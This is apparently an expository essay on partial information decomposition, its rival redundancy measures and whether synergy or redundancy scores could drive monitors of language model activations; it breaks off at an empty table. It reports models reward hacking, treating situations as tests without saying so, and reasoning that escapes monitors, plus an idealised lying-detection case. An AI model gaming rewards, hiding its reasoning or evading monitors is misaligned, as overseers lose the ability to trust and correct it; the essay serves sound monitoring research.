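# Partial information decomposition as a signal for monitoring model internals

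## What the decomposition measures and what a monitor needs

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method from information theory that splits the information several variables provide about another variable into parts. One part is information that the variables share, other parts are information that only one of them provides, and the last is information available only from the variables in combination. Williams and Beer introduced PID in 2010, and researchers have since applied it to brain recordings, gene regulation, labour markets and artificial neural networks. A practical question for people who work on the safety of large language models is whether one of these parts, computed from the internals of a running model, could serve as a warning that the model is doing something harmful.

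### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on heads will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

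I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y for someone who knows X. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result. Before the report the listener faces 1 bit of uncertainty, and afterwards 0.47 bits, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. A perfect witness would supply the full bit. So would a witness who always lies, because the listener can simply reverse the report. A witness who guesses supplies nothing. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, and for that reason, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, point out, it picks up every kind of dependence, where correlation mainly picks up straight-line ones.

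### Four atoms, three equations

If a second witness also reports on the coin, PID treats each report as a source, X₁ or X₂, and the coin as the target, Y. The decomposition has four parts, called atoms. Redundancy (R) is information about the target that each source carries on its own. Unique information (U₁ or U₂) is information that one source carries and the other does not, so there are two such atoms. Synergy (S) is information available only from the two sources together.

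Liardi and colleagues illustrate the two less familiar atoms, synergy and redundancy, with letters. If a sender posts an encrypted message in one envelope and the key in another, the information is synergistic, because the recipient learns nothing about the message from either letter alone but can read all of it with both. The information is redundant if the sender instead posts the same unencrypted message twice.

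Three equations tie the atoms to quantities that Shannon's theory already defines:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The first two express the idea that whatever a source gives alone is either available from the other source too or it is not. The third adds up everything the pair gives jointly. All three left-hand sides follow from the probabilities. The right-hand sides hold four unknowns, so one of them stays free. Fix R and the rest follow: U₁ is I(X₁;Y) − R, U₂ is I(X₂;Y) − R, and

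S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + R.

Suppose each of the two witnesses is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They agree 82% of the time, in which case they are almost certainly right, and when they disagree, either is equally likely to be right. Each report alone carries 0.53 bits, and the two together carry 0.74. If redundancy is R, the formulas give 0.53 − R for each unique atom and R − 0.32 for synergy. Requiring every atom to be nonnegative limits redundancy to between 0.32 and 0.53 bits and synergy to between 0 and 0.21, but classical information theory doesn't determine the values within those ranges.

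The decomposition therefore needs an added definition, usually a formula for redundancy, which is called a measure. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. The number of atoms also grows quickly with the number of sources, because new kinds of atoms appear, such as the information that source 1 shares with sources 2 and 3 taken as a pair. Three sources give 18 atoms and four give 166.

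### Two cases with an agreed answer

In some systems, the equations determine all the atoms as long as none can be negative. For example, suppose X₁, X₂ and Y are all the same fair bit. Each source alone carries 1 bit about Y, and so does the pair. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U₂ + S = 0, and subtracting the second from the third gives U₁ + S = 0. Since no atom is negative, U₁, U₂ and S must all be zero, and the redundancy is 1 bit.

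The opposite case is XOR, short for "exclusive or". Two people each toss a fair coin independently, and the target is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When X₁ is 0, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same holds for every other value of either source alone. So I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y) are both zero, while the two sources together determine Y and carry 1 bit about it. If we again assume that no atom is negative, the first two equations force redundancy and both unique atoms to zero, so the whole bit is synergy. The encrypted letter has the same structure, because a one-bit message hidden by a random one-bit key is the XOR of the key and the coded text.

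One combination of atoms needs no added definition at all. Add the first two equations and subtract the third:

I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y) = (R + U₁) + (R + U₂) − (R + U₁ + U₂ + S) = R − S.

This is the co-information. (Some authors use the opposite sign.) It is +1 bit for the identical sources, −1 bit for XOR and +0.32 bits for the two fallible witnesses, whichever measure is used. But it gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, so it is zero both for a pair of sources with neither and for a pair with a full bit of each.

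A similar subtraction gives I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = U₁ + S. The left side is the conditional mutual information I(X₁;Y|X₂), which is the information the first source adds about Y when the second is already known. This classical quantity also combines two terms, unique information and synergy, and separating them again requires a definition.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. A layer's attention heads bring in information from other tokens, mostly earlier ones. Each of its neurons adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Activations are the numbers these parts produce on a particular input. In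 a PID of a model, the sources might be the activations of two attention heads, and the target might be a label that marks whether the conversation is harmful.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off. A monitor uses such a reading to compute a score while the model runs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also sets off more false alarms.

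A recent example is *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. It studied reward hacking, in which a model meets a task's scoring criteria without doing the intended work, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire counted such behaviour in 50 to 96% of recorded attempts, across three open-weight models and three benchmarks. To find a direction in activation space that accompanies the behaviour, the researchers took the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. They checked what the direction represented by looking at the internet passages that activated it most, which included ones about gaming speed tests and about a program that cheated by hiding data in an image. Their probes caught cases that a second model had missed when reading the first one's written reasoning.

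That last result bears on why developers want such monitors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is a worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that monitors which inspect activations directly have become more urgent. In December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

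*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) offers an alternative to probes. It trains one model to turn an activation into a text description and another to turn the description back into the activation. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. All these tools try to recover what an activation contains, whereas PID would measure how that content is spread over the parts of the network.

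### Why synergy and redundancy matter to a monitor builder

Synergy matters because checks on single components cannot detect it. Suppose one head's activation encodes whether the model internally represents a claim as true, and another's encodes whether the model is about to assert or deny it. The model is lying when the two don't match. If both bits are evenly balanced and independent, this is an XOR, so a probe on either head alone does no better than chance, however many examples it trains on, even though the two activations together determine whether the model is lying. A builder who tests components one at a time would discard both heads as useless. The case is idealised, since real activations are rarely this clean.

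Synergy does not, however, measure how hard a property is to detect. In the XOR case, a probe that compares a weighted sum of the two bits with one cut-off fails even when it reads both heads, so detection requires a slightly richer classifier. If the target is instead 1 only when both bits are 1, co-information is −0.19 bits, so synergy is at least 0.19 bits under any measure without negative atoms. Yet the same kind of probe, reading both bits, gets every case right. Synergy also occurs in harmless computation, such as checking whether two names match, which has the same structure as the lie.

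Redundancy is useful to a monitor because it can provide a backup. If two components each carry the information that a conversation is harmful, a detector on one may still work when retraining or a deliberate attack spoils the detector on the other. How good the backup is depends on whether the two components make the same mistakes, which the redundancy atom doesn't measure. If the second of the two witnesses merely repeats the first, each still carries 0.53 bits and redundancy is also 0.53 bits, its maximum, but the pair carries no more than one witness did. The witnesses with independent mistakes had no more redundancy than that, possibly a good deal less, yet together they gave the listener 0.74 bits. A builder who picked the most redundant pair of components could therefore end up with two detectors that fail on the same inputs.

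### Five requirements for a trustworthy signal

A score built from these atoms seems to need five properties before it can be used to trigger an alarm. The first is a fixed meaning, so that "0.2 bits of synergy" refers to the same thing in every report. For the fallible witnesses, synergy can validly be 0.2 bits or zero, depending on the measure. If a threshold makes sense under only one measure, there must be a reason, based on the monitoring task, to use that measure.

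The signal also has to be stable. A slight update to the model, or a slight shift in the questions users ask, changes the probability distribution a little, and the score should then change only a little. Liardi and colleagues include this requirement, called continuity, in their catalogue of properties for redundancy. All the classical information quantities are continuous, but continuity received little attention in PID until recently. It is only a minimum requirement, because a continuous score can still be steep enough to cross an alarm threshold after a trivial update.

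The third requirement is that the monitor's builder can state the estimation error for each atom, because the true distribution of a model's activations is unknown and every atom must be estimated from a finite sample. An estimate of 0.05 ± 0.10 bits, for example, can't show whether the true value is above a threshold of 0.08 bits. Synergy is especially prone to estimation error because its formula combines three mutual information terms and a redundancy term, each with its own error.

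Mutual information is an average over a whole distribution, whereas a monitor usually has to assess one conversation. The average can be broken into values for single outcomes, each equal to log₂ of p(y|x)/p(y). In the coin example, the value is +0.85 bits when the witness is right and −2.32 bits when the witness is wrong, giving a weighted average of 0.53 bits. But computing either value requires knowing how the coin really fell. If the target is "this conversation is harmful", the builder would need to know already what the monitor is supposed to find out. The fourth requirement is therefore either a value for one input that the builder can compute without the answer, or a value for a batch whose size and source are stated. A batch score could show that a model has changed since last month, but not which conversation to stop.

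Finally, the signal must improve on a plain probe trained on the same activations and labels, when the two are compared at the same false-alarm rate. This is a demanding baseline. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons, chosen without any training, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. In theory, a score that a monitor computes for an input from two activations cannot carry more information about the target than the activations themselves, so an ideal probe on the pair would match or beat it. PID can therefore add something only where real probes fall short of that ideal. Real probes need labels, they can miss behaviour unlike their training examples, and somebody has to decide which components they should read together.

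## The rival definitions of redundancy

The formulas for redundancy give different results because they are based on different ideas of what it means for two sources to carry the same information. A two-input logic gate is enough to show most of these differences.

### The AND gate

Suppose one attention head's activation indicates whether a conversation concerns a dangerous pathogen, and another's indicates whether the user wants production instructions. Each indicator is 0 or 1, and the harm label is 1 only when both are 1. If the indicators are independent fair bits, this is an AND gate.

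The label is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits, and the two inputs together determine it completely. Knowing that one input is 0 also determines the label, but if that input is 1, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One input therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so each input alone carries 0.311 bits. If redundancy is R, each unique atom is 0.311 − R and synergy is R + 0.189. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits under every measure, and if no atom is negative, R lies between 0 and 0.311.

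Both ends of that range can be defended. The independence of the inputs suggests that they share nothing, but an observer learns the same thing from a 0 on either input, that the label is 0, so they also seem to share a good deal.

### The smaller amount: I_min and MMI

Williams and Beer proposed the first measure, I_min, together with the method itself in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). It takes the target's outcomes one at a time. The information that source Xᵢ gives about a particular outcome y is

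I(Xᵢ;Y=y) = Σₓ p(x|y) log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)],

and redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' values, averaged over outcomes:

I_min = Σ_y p(y) · min{I(X₁;Y=y), I(X₂;Y=y)}.

The minimum is the least information an observer with any one source can get about the outcome that occurs. In the AND gate, each input gives 1 bit when the label is 1 and 0.08 bits when the label is 0. The inputs give equal amounts in both cases, so taking the minimum changes nothing, and the weighted average is the full 0.311 bits.

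MMI, short for minimum mutual information, skips the separate outcomes and compares the totals:

R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

For the AND gate, the MMI redundancy is again 0.311 bits. Barrett introduced MMI for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, and it has become one of the most popular measures because it is easy to compute. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), for example, uses it as the redundancy function, which the general framework leaves unspecified. No measure with nonnegative atoms can give more redundancy than MMI, and MMI never assigns unique information to the weaker of the two sources.

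The standard objection to both formulas is that they compare amounts of information and ignore its content. Harder and colleagues raised it against I_min in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), using a target that copies two independent bits. Another example is a lamp that shows red, amber or green equally often, with one sensor that responds only to red and another that responds only to green. Each sensor carries 0.918 bits about the colour. MMI counts all of that as redundant and gives neither sensor unique information, although only the red sensor can distinguish red from amber. I_min gives a lower redundancy, 0.585 bits, because it takes the minimum separately for each colour, and the green sensor is less informative about red while the red sensor is less informative about green.

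The objection is weaker for Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target. Barrett proved that in this case, every nonnegative measure whose redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target must equal MMI. But a yes-or-no label for harm isn't Gaussian, so someone building a monitor can't rely on that result.

### BROJA and Blackwell's ordering

In *Quantifying unique information* (2013), Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues based their measure on the usefulness of information. They argued that if a source has unique information, there must be some situation in which having that source is an advantage. Their measure is called BROJA, after the initials of their five surnames, though Griffith and Koch arrived at the same formula independently.

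They consider decision problems in which an agent sees one source and then chooses one of several actions. The reward depends on the action and on the target's actual value. X₁ has unique information with respect to X₂ if, in at least one such problem, an agent who sees X₁ can expect a higher reward than an agent who sees X₂.

Nobody could check every possible decision problem, but a theorem of Blackwell's makes that unnecessary. X₁ is at least as good as X₂ in all of them exactly when someone who sees only X₁ could produce a statistically perfect imitation of X₂ by adding noise. In symbols, there must be probabilities k(x₂|x₁), which do not depend on the target, such that

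p(x₂|y) = Σ_{x₁} k(x₂|x₁) p(x₁|y).

If one witness to a coin toss is right 90% of the time and another is right 80% of the time, anyone with the better report can imitate the worse one by randomly reversing it one time in eight, so the worse witness has no unique information. Blackwell's ordering ranks one source above another when the first can be used to imitate the second in this way, but it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, a lamp may be red, green or another color, with one sensor that detects only red and another that detects only green. Neither sensor can be used to imitate the other, and which one is more useful depends on whether someone is rewarded for spotting red or green.

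This tells us when unique information is zero, but not how large it is otherwise. To get an amount, Bertschinger and colleagues observed that the possibility of imitation depends only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. They proposed that the amount of unique information should depend on nothing more. They then considered the set Δ_P of all joint distributions Q that have the same X₁–Y pairs and the same X₂–Y pairs as the true distribution P, and defined

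U₁ = min over Q in Δ_P of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂).

Conditional mutual information is the sum of unique information and synergy. If unique information is the same throughout the set, only synergy varies with Q, and the minimum equals U₁ as long as some Q in the set has no synergy. BROJA assumes that such a Q exists. Bertschinger and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that synergy depends on the joint behaviour of all three variables, so the two source–target relations alone should not be enough to show that synergy exists. Redundancy then equals the largest co-information in the set.

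For the AND gate, both inputs are 1 when the label is 1, and each input is 0 two-thirds of the time when the label is 0. Δ_P therefore includes a distribution in which the two inputs always match. In that distribution, neither input adds information about the label beyond what the other gives, so the minimum is zero. This leaves no unique information, 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. For the lamp, the colour determines both sensors, so Δ_P contains only the true distribution. Redundancy then equals the co-information, 0.252 bits, each sensor has 0.667 bits of unique information, and there is no synergy.

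BROJA is attractive for monitoring because raising an alarm is itself a decision problem, with two actions and a penalty for each kind of mistake. If a head has no unique information with respect to another, an ideal detector on that head cannot outperform an ideal detector on the other, whatever the penalties. Positive unique information guarantees an advantage in at least one decision problem, but that may not be the one the builder faces.

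The main criticism is that BROJA inflates the correlation between the sources. In the AND gate, it gives two independent inputs the redundancy they would have as copies. Similarly, for the two witnesses who are each right 90% of the time, it gives a redundancy of 0.53 bits whether the second witness makes independent mistakes or repeats the first. Liardi and colleagues also report the objection that the decision problem behind the measure is too narrow. When Ince extended it to a broader class of games, unique information no longer depended only on the source–target relations.

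### I_dep: adding one dependency at a time

James and colleagues, in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017), proposed a measure that does take account of how the sources relate to each other. Their idea is to rebuild the distribution one dependency at a time. At each stage they keep a chosen set of dependencies and use the maximum-entropy distribution, which has those dependencies and as little other structure as possible. The unique information of X₁ is the least that adding the X₁–Y dependency ever contributes to what the sources jointly tell us about the target. With two sources this reduces to

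U₁ = min{I_A(X₁;Y|X₂), I_B(X₁;Y|X₂)},

where distribution A keeps only the two source–target dependencies and distribution B also keeps the dependency between the sources.

In the AND gate, A makes the inputs independent given the target, and I_A(X₁;Y|X₂) is 0.230 bits. For B, the gate's own distribution is the only one consistent with the three pairwise dependencies, so I_B(X₁;Y|X₂) is 0.5 bits. The unique information is the smaller value, 0.230 bits, which leaves 0.082 bits of redundancy and 0.270 bits of synergy. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, interpret the 0.082 bits as the mutual information the two inputs would have with each other if the target were the only thing connecting them.

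I_dep conflicts with Blackwell's criterion, since both inputs of the gate relate to the label in the same way, yet each has unique information. But it separates the two pairs of witnesses that BROJA cannot. For witnesses with independent mistakes, redundancy is 0.32 bits, each witness has 0.21 bits of unique information, and synergy is zero. If one witness repeats the other, redundancy is still 0.53 bits.

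### Pointwise measures

Pointwise measures define redundancy for each outcome using the single-outcome values of mutual information, i(x;y) = log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)], and then average over outcomes. This approach allows negative atoms. Three of these measures have attracted the most attention.

Ince's common change in surprisal (CCS) counts a case as redundant only when both sources push belief in the same direction. The candidate value is the single-outcome version of co-information,

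i(x₁;y) + i(x₂;y) − i(x₁,x₂;y).

Ince's measure counts a case's pointwise co-information only if it has the same sign as each of the three information terms used to compute it. Otherwise, the case contributes zero. Ince computes these values on the maximum-entropy distribution that preserves all three pairwise marginals, which for the AND gate is the gate's own distribution.

Finn and Lizier split each value into two parts before comparing the sources. With h(x) = −log₂ p(x), the identity i(x;y) = h(x) − h(x|y) separates specificity, which is how surprising the observation is, from ambiguity, which is how surprising it remains once the outcome is known. Specificity counts towards the truth and ambiguity counts against it. They take the smaller value of each:

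r = min{h(x₁), h(x₂)} − min{h(x₁|y), h(x₂|y)}.

Makkeh and colleagues' shared exclusions measure imagines an observer who learns only that X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂, without learning which. Redundancy is what that weaker statement reveals about the outcome:

r = log₂ [p(y | X₁=x₁ or X₂=x₂)/p(y)].

These are the values for the four equally likely cases of the AND gate, in bits:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | CCS | Specificity and ambiguity | Shared exclusions |
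|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.170 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.170 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.415 |
| Average | | | 0.104 | 0.561 | 0.123 |

When the inputs differ, the 0 raises the probability of the correct label and the 1 lowers it, so CCS assigns no redundancy. When both inputs are 1, each provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2, so CCS has no overlap to count. Specificity and ambiguity give 1 bit of redundancy when both inputs are 1, because the two inputs are equally surprising before the label is known and neither is surprising afterward.

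Redundancy of 0.561 bits is more than either input carries, so each unique atom must be −0.25 bits. The negative value can be interpreted as misinformation. If X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0, the label is 0, but someone who sees only X₁ raises the probability of a 1 from a quarter to a half. Seeing X₁ is misleading here in a way that seeing X₂ could not be. This misinformation amounts to 1 bit and occurs a quarter of the time, which gives the −0.25.

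Negative atoms make averages hard to interpret, because an average near zero may mean that a source has no unique information or that helpful and misleading cases have cancelled out. All three formulas also contain the true outcome y, which a monitor doesn't have. CCS is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse a sign and remove a whole term from the sum, whereas the shared exclusions measure varies smoothly.

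The seven measures give the following atoms for the AND gate, in bits:

| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| CCS | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| Specificity and ambiguity | 0.561 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0.750 |
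| Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.311 |

### One number separates them

Suppose a researcher decomposing the information from two sources switches measures, and redundancy rises by δ bits. Each source's total information about the target stays the same, so both unique atoms must fall by δ. The joint total also stays the same, so synergy must rise by δ to offset the net loss from the other three atoms. With two sources, then, the results from any two measures differ by a single number. Moving from I_dep to BROJA on the AND gate, for example, adds 0.23 bits to both redundancy and synergy and subtracts 0.23 bits from each unique atom.

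It follows that a definition which yields more redundancy also yields more synergy. A high synergy value may therefore come from the redundancy formula rather than from anything the sources do jointly. Van Santen and colleagues tested this on simulated yes-or-no targets whose log-odds were a sum of contributions from two binary inputs, with no interaction term. A logistic probe that reads both inputs has this form, so it could model such a target exactly. MMI gave synergy above 1% of the total information in 86% of these systems. In 46% of them there was no net synergy, so another nonnegative measure could have put synergy at zero.

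Van Santen and colleagues also found a common form behind several measures that puts them in order. Take a set of distributions that share certain features with the true one, find the largest co-information in the set, and use that as redundancy, or zero if it is negative. BROJA's set shares the two source–target relations. MMI's set shares only the two numbers I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y), so it is larger. I_dep's set is smaller than BROJA's, because all its members but one must also preserve the relation between the sources. A larger set can only raise the maximum, which gives

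I_dep ≤ BROJA ≤ MMI

for the redundancy of any two-source system. I_min falls between BROJA and MMI. This follows from a result of Bertschinger and colleagues, who proved that BROJA gives the least redundancy and synergy of any continuous, nonnegative measure that depends only on the source–target relations.

The information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi, a method for ranking the importance of features, gives the lowest redundancy of all. Its set contains only the true distribution, so redundancy is the co-information when that is positive and zero otherwise. For the AND gate, it gives no redundancy, 0.311 bits of unique information for each input and 0.189 bits of synergy. Hi-Fi keeps its values for both redundancy and synergy low, but it can miss them when both are present. If two sources share one bit of the target and determine a second bit by XOR, co-information is zero and Hi-Fi gives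 zero redundancy and zero synergy, whereas I_min, MMI, BROJA and I_dep all give one bit of each.

The order held in each of 800 random distributions that Van Santen and colleagues generated. On a scale from 0 (Hi-Fi) to 1 (MMI), BROJA's median position was 1.00 for binary variables and 0.63 for variables with three values, while I_dep's medians lay between 0.13 and 0.23. The pointwise measures have no fixed place on the scale. They produced a negative atom in 26 to 97% of the distributions, depending on the measure and the kind of distribution.

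The gaps between measures also change from one system to the next. BROJA and I_dep agree on the lamp, where I_min gives more than twice as much redundancy. For the two independent witnesses, BROJA and I_min agree at 0.53 bits, while I_dep gives 0.32. So no conversion factor could turn a threshold set under one measure into a threshold for another.

The choice of measure does not affect the co-information, which is redundancy minus synergy, or the difference between the two unique atoms, which is always I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y). Measures must therefore agree on whether a pair of sources is mainly redundant or mainly synergistic, so finding that they do is uninformative. Van Santen and colleagues make this point about a recent study of symptom networks that compared five measures and reported consistent patterns. All nonnegative measures agree completely when one source carries no information about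 the target, or none beyond what the other carries.

### The remaining twelve

Three of the other measures in Liardi and colleagues' catalogue define redundancy as the most information about the target that a third variable Q can carry, where an observer could obtain Q from either source. Griffith and colleagues first required Q to be an exact function of each source, which makes redundancy zero whenever every combination of source values is possible, as it would be with noisy activations. They later relaxed the condition, and Kolchinsky relaxed it further in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019), where Q need only be inferior to each source in Blackwell's ordering. Kolchinsky also dropped the usual link between redundancy and synergy and defined the sources' combined information separately. Two more measures use Blackwell's ordering. Venkatesh and Schamberg's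 is for Gaussian systems, and Mages and colleagues' compares the trade-offs between true and false positives that each source makes possible. The measures of Harder and colleagues and of Niu and Quinn are geometric and project one distribution onto a set of others. Goodwell and Kumar interpolate between Hi-Fi's redundancy and MMI's according to how strongly the sources depend on each other, so the AND gate's independent inputs have no redundancy. James and colleagues studied a relative of BROJA that maximises entropy instead of minimising information. Sigtermans, and Lyu and colleagues, borrowed ideas from the study of causation. The remaining measure, which is unpublished but implemented in a software package, maximises co-information over functions of the sources.

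### Three or more sources

A builder will usually want to compare more than two components. Williams and Beer handle this case by arranging the atoms in a redundancy lattice, where each position is a list of groups of sources. For instance, the position {1}{2,3} stands for information that an observer can get from source 1 alone and also from sources 2 and 3 read together. No group in a list may contain another, since anyone who has sources 1 and 2 already has source 1.

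A position lies below another if every group in the higher list contains some group from the lower one. So {1}{2} lies below {1}, because whatever is available from either source is certainly available from source 1. The redundancy function I_∩ gives each position a cumulative total, which includes everything beneath it. To get the atom I_∂ at position α, one subtracts the atoms below:

I_∂(α) = I_∩(α) − Σ_{β below α} I_∂(β).

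With two sources, this reproduces the familiar equations. The atom at the bottom, {1}{2}, is the redundancy R, the atom at {1} is I(X₁;Y) − R, and the atom at the top, {1,2}, is the joint information minus the other three atoms.

With three sources there are 18 positions. They include information that all three share, information that only sources 1 and 2 share, and more exotic atoms such as {1,2}{1,3}, which is available from two different pairs but from no single source. Shannon's theory supplies one equation for each group of sources, and the number of equations falls far behind the number of atoms:

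| Sources | Atoms | Equations | Values left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 151 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 | 7,548 |

With two sources, any two redundancy measures differ by a single number, but with three sources it can take eleven numbers to describe the difference. With six sources, the decomposition has 7,828,352 atoms.

Eight of the 19 measures give a complete decomposition only for two sources: BROJA, I_dep, the two geometric measures, Venkatesh and Schamberg's, Goodwell and Kumar's, James and colleagues' relative of BROJA, and Lyu and colleagues'. I_dep has this limit because it defines unique information, which determines the other atoms for two sources but leaves most of them undetermined for more. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proved that no extension of BROJA to the lattice can keep every atom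 nonnegative. Only I_min, MMI and Mages and colleagues' measure have nonnegative atoms for any number of sources. The remaining eight, including the three pointwise measures, extend to more than two sources but can then produce negative atoms.

Researchers commonly avoid the problem by merging sources. They might compare one attention head with all the other heads treated as a single source, which brings the decomposition back to four atoms. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend BROJA's unique information for this purpose. It still measures the advantage one source has over all the rest, and it cannot grow when the researcher adds variables to the rest.

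MMI is a poor choice here. If the merged heads carry at least as much information about the target as the single head, as they normally will, the single head's unique information is zero by construction. Everything it adds to the others then appears as synergy. Van Santen and colleagues cite the symptom-network study as an example. It merged the other symptoms in this way, used MMI as its main measure and found unique information at or near zero for every connection. They also give a simple linear system with no interactions in which MMI still classifies 17% of the total information as synergy.

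### How the nineteen measures compare

Liardi and colleagues checked each measure against about twenty proposed properties of redundancy and grouped the measures by the properties they satisfy. The three pointwise measures are furthest from the rest because they allow redundancy to be negative. Lyu and colleagues' measure and the maximum-entropy relative of BROJA form a small group, and both can assign unique information to a source even when the other source is an identical copy. The three measures built on a third variable Q keep redundancy nonnegative but allow other atoms to be negative.

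The other eleven measures form the main group, and all but Sigtermans' keep every atom nonnegative with two sources. Within this group, I_min and MMI are similar to Mages and colleagues' measure because all three extend to any number of sources without negative atoms. BROJA is similar to Harder and colleagues' measure and Venkatesh and Schamberg's because all three depend only on the source–target relations and are limited to two sources. I_dep belongs with the measures that also use the relation between the sources.

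BROJA satisfies the most properties, 16, and CCS the fewest, 5. The count favours BROJA less than it seems to, because several properties follow from others. Liardi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the properties were enough to reproduce the main groups. Some properties also matter much more to a monitor than others. Requiring continuity, for example, rules out CCS, the three measures built on Q and the unpublished measure. Harder and colleagues' measure is continuous only when every combination of values has nonzero probability. BROJA, MMI, I_min and I_dep are all continuous, so the requirement does not help to choose among them. Liardi and colleagues did not compare the measures on real data.

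## Paradoxes and impossibility theorems

Several theorems show that no measure of redundancy can have every property that redundancy ought to have, because some of the most natural properties are incompatible. We therefore can't choose a measure by requiring all of them. The dispute behind these theorems began with a system of two coins.

### The two-bit copy

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them, Y = (X₁, X₂). Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2 bits. The co-information is therefore zero, so redundancy and synergy must be equal. If no atom is negative, both can be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

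I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy because it takes the smaller of the amounts the two sources provide about each target value, and both amounts are always 1 bit. This leaves no unique information, and synergy must also be 1 bit. BROJA gives no redundancy, no synergy and 1 bit of unique information for each source.

BROJA's answer fits the intuition that two independent coins have nothing in common and each source reveals a different half of the target. Harder and colleagues turned this intuition into the identity property, which requires the redundancy between two sources to equal their mutual information when the target is a copy of both. Ince later proposed a weaker version, independent identity, which requires only that redundancy be zero when the copied sources are independent. Liardi and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a system that changes over time. If two elements each depend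 mainly on their own past, and the target is the future state of both, one would expect each element's past to provide mostly unique information.

The argument for some redundancy begins by renaming the target's outcomes:

| X₁ | X₂ | Target as a pair | Target as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 01 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | C |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | D |

If the target is a copy of two independent bits, X₁ and X₂, its values 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be renamed A, B, C and D. Renaming doesn't change any probabilities, so it shouldn't change any amount of information either. But the new labels have no first and second halves for the sources to reveal. Seeing X₁ = 0 rules out C and D, and seeing X₂ = 0 rules out B and D, so when the outcome is A, both sources rule out D. Finn and Lizier count this as shared information, even though the sources are independent.

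The shared exclusions measure quantifies a similar idea. If the outcome is A, an observer of either source knows that at least one of the bits is 0. That leaves A, B and C, so the probability of A rises from a quarter to a third, and the redundancy is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The other three outcomes give the same value.

The disagreement is about whether the target's parts matter. If the target is two separate facts, zero redundancy is natural. If it is one fact with four possible values, there is no particular reason to expect zero redundancy. The probabilities alone don't determine which description is right.

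### More detail, less redundancy

Redundancy can also fall when the target becomes more detailed. In the earlier AND gate, BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy about the harm label. If the builder replaces that label with one that separately records whether the conversation concerns a pathogen and whether the user wants production instructions, BROJA's redundancy falls to zero. The new label contains all the information in the old one, but it is a copy of the two input bits, and BROJA assigns no redundancy in that case.

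The seven measures give these redundancies for the two labels, in bits:

| Measure | Harm label only | Both facts recorded |
|---|---|---|
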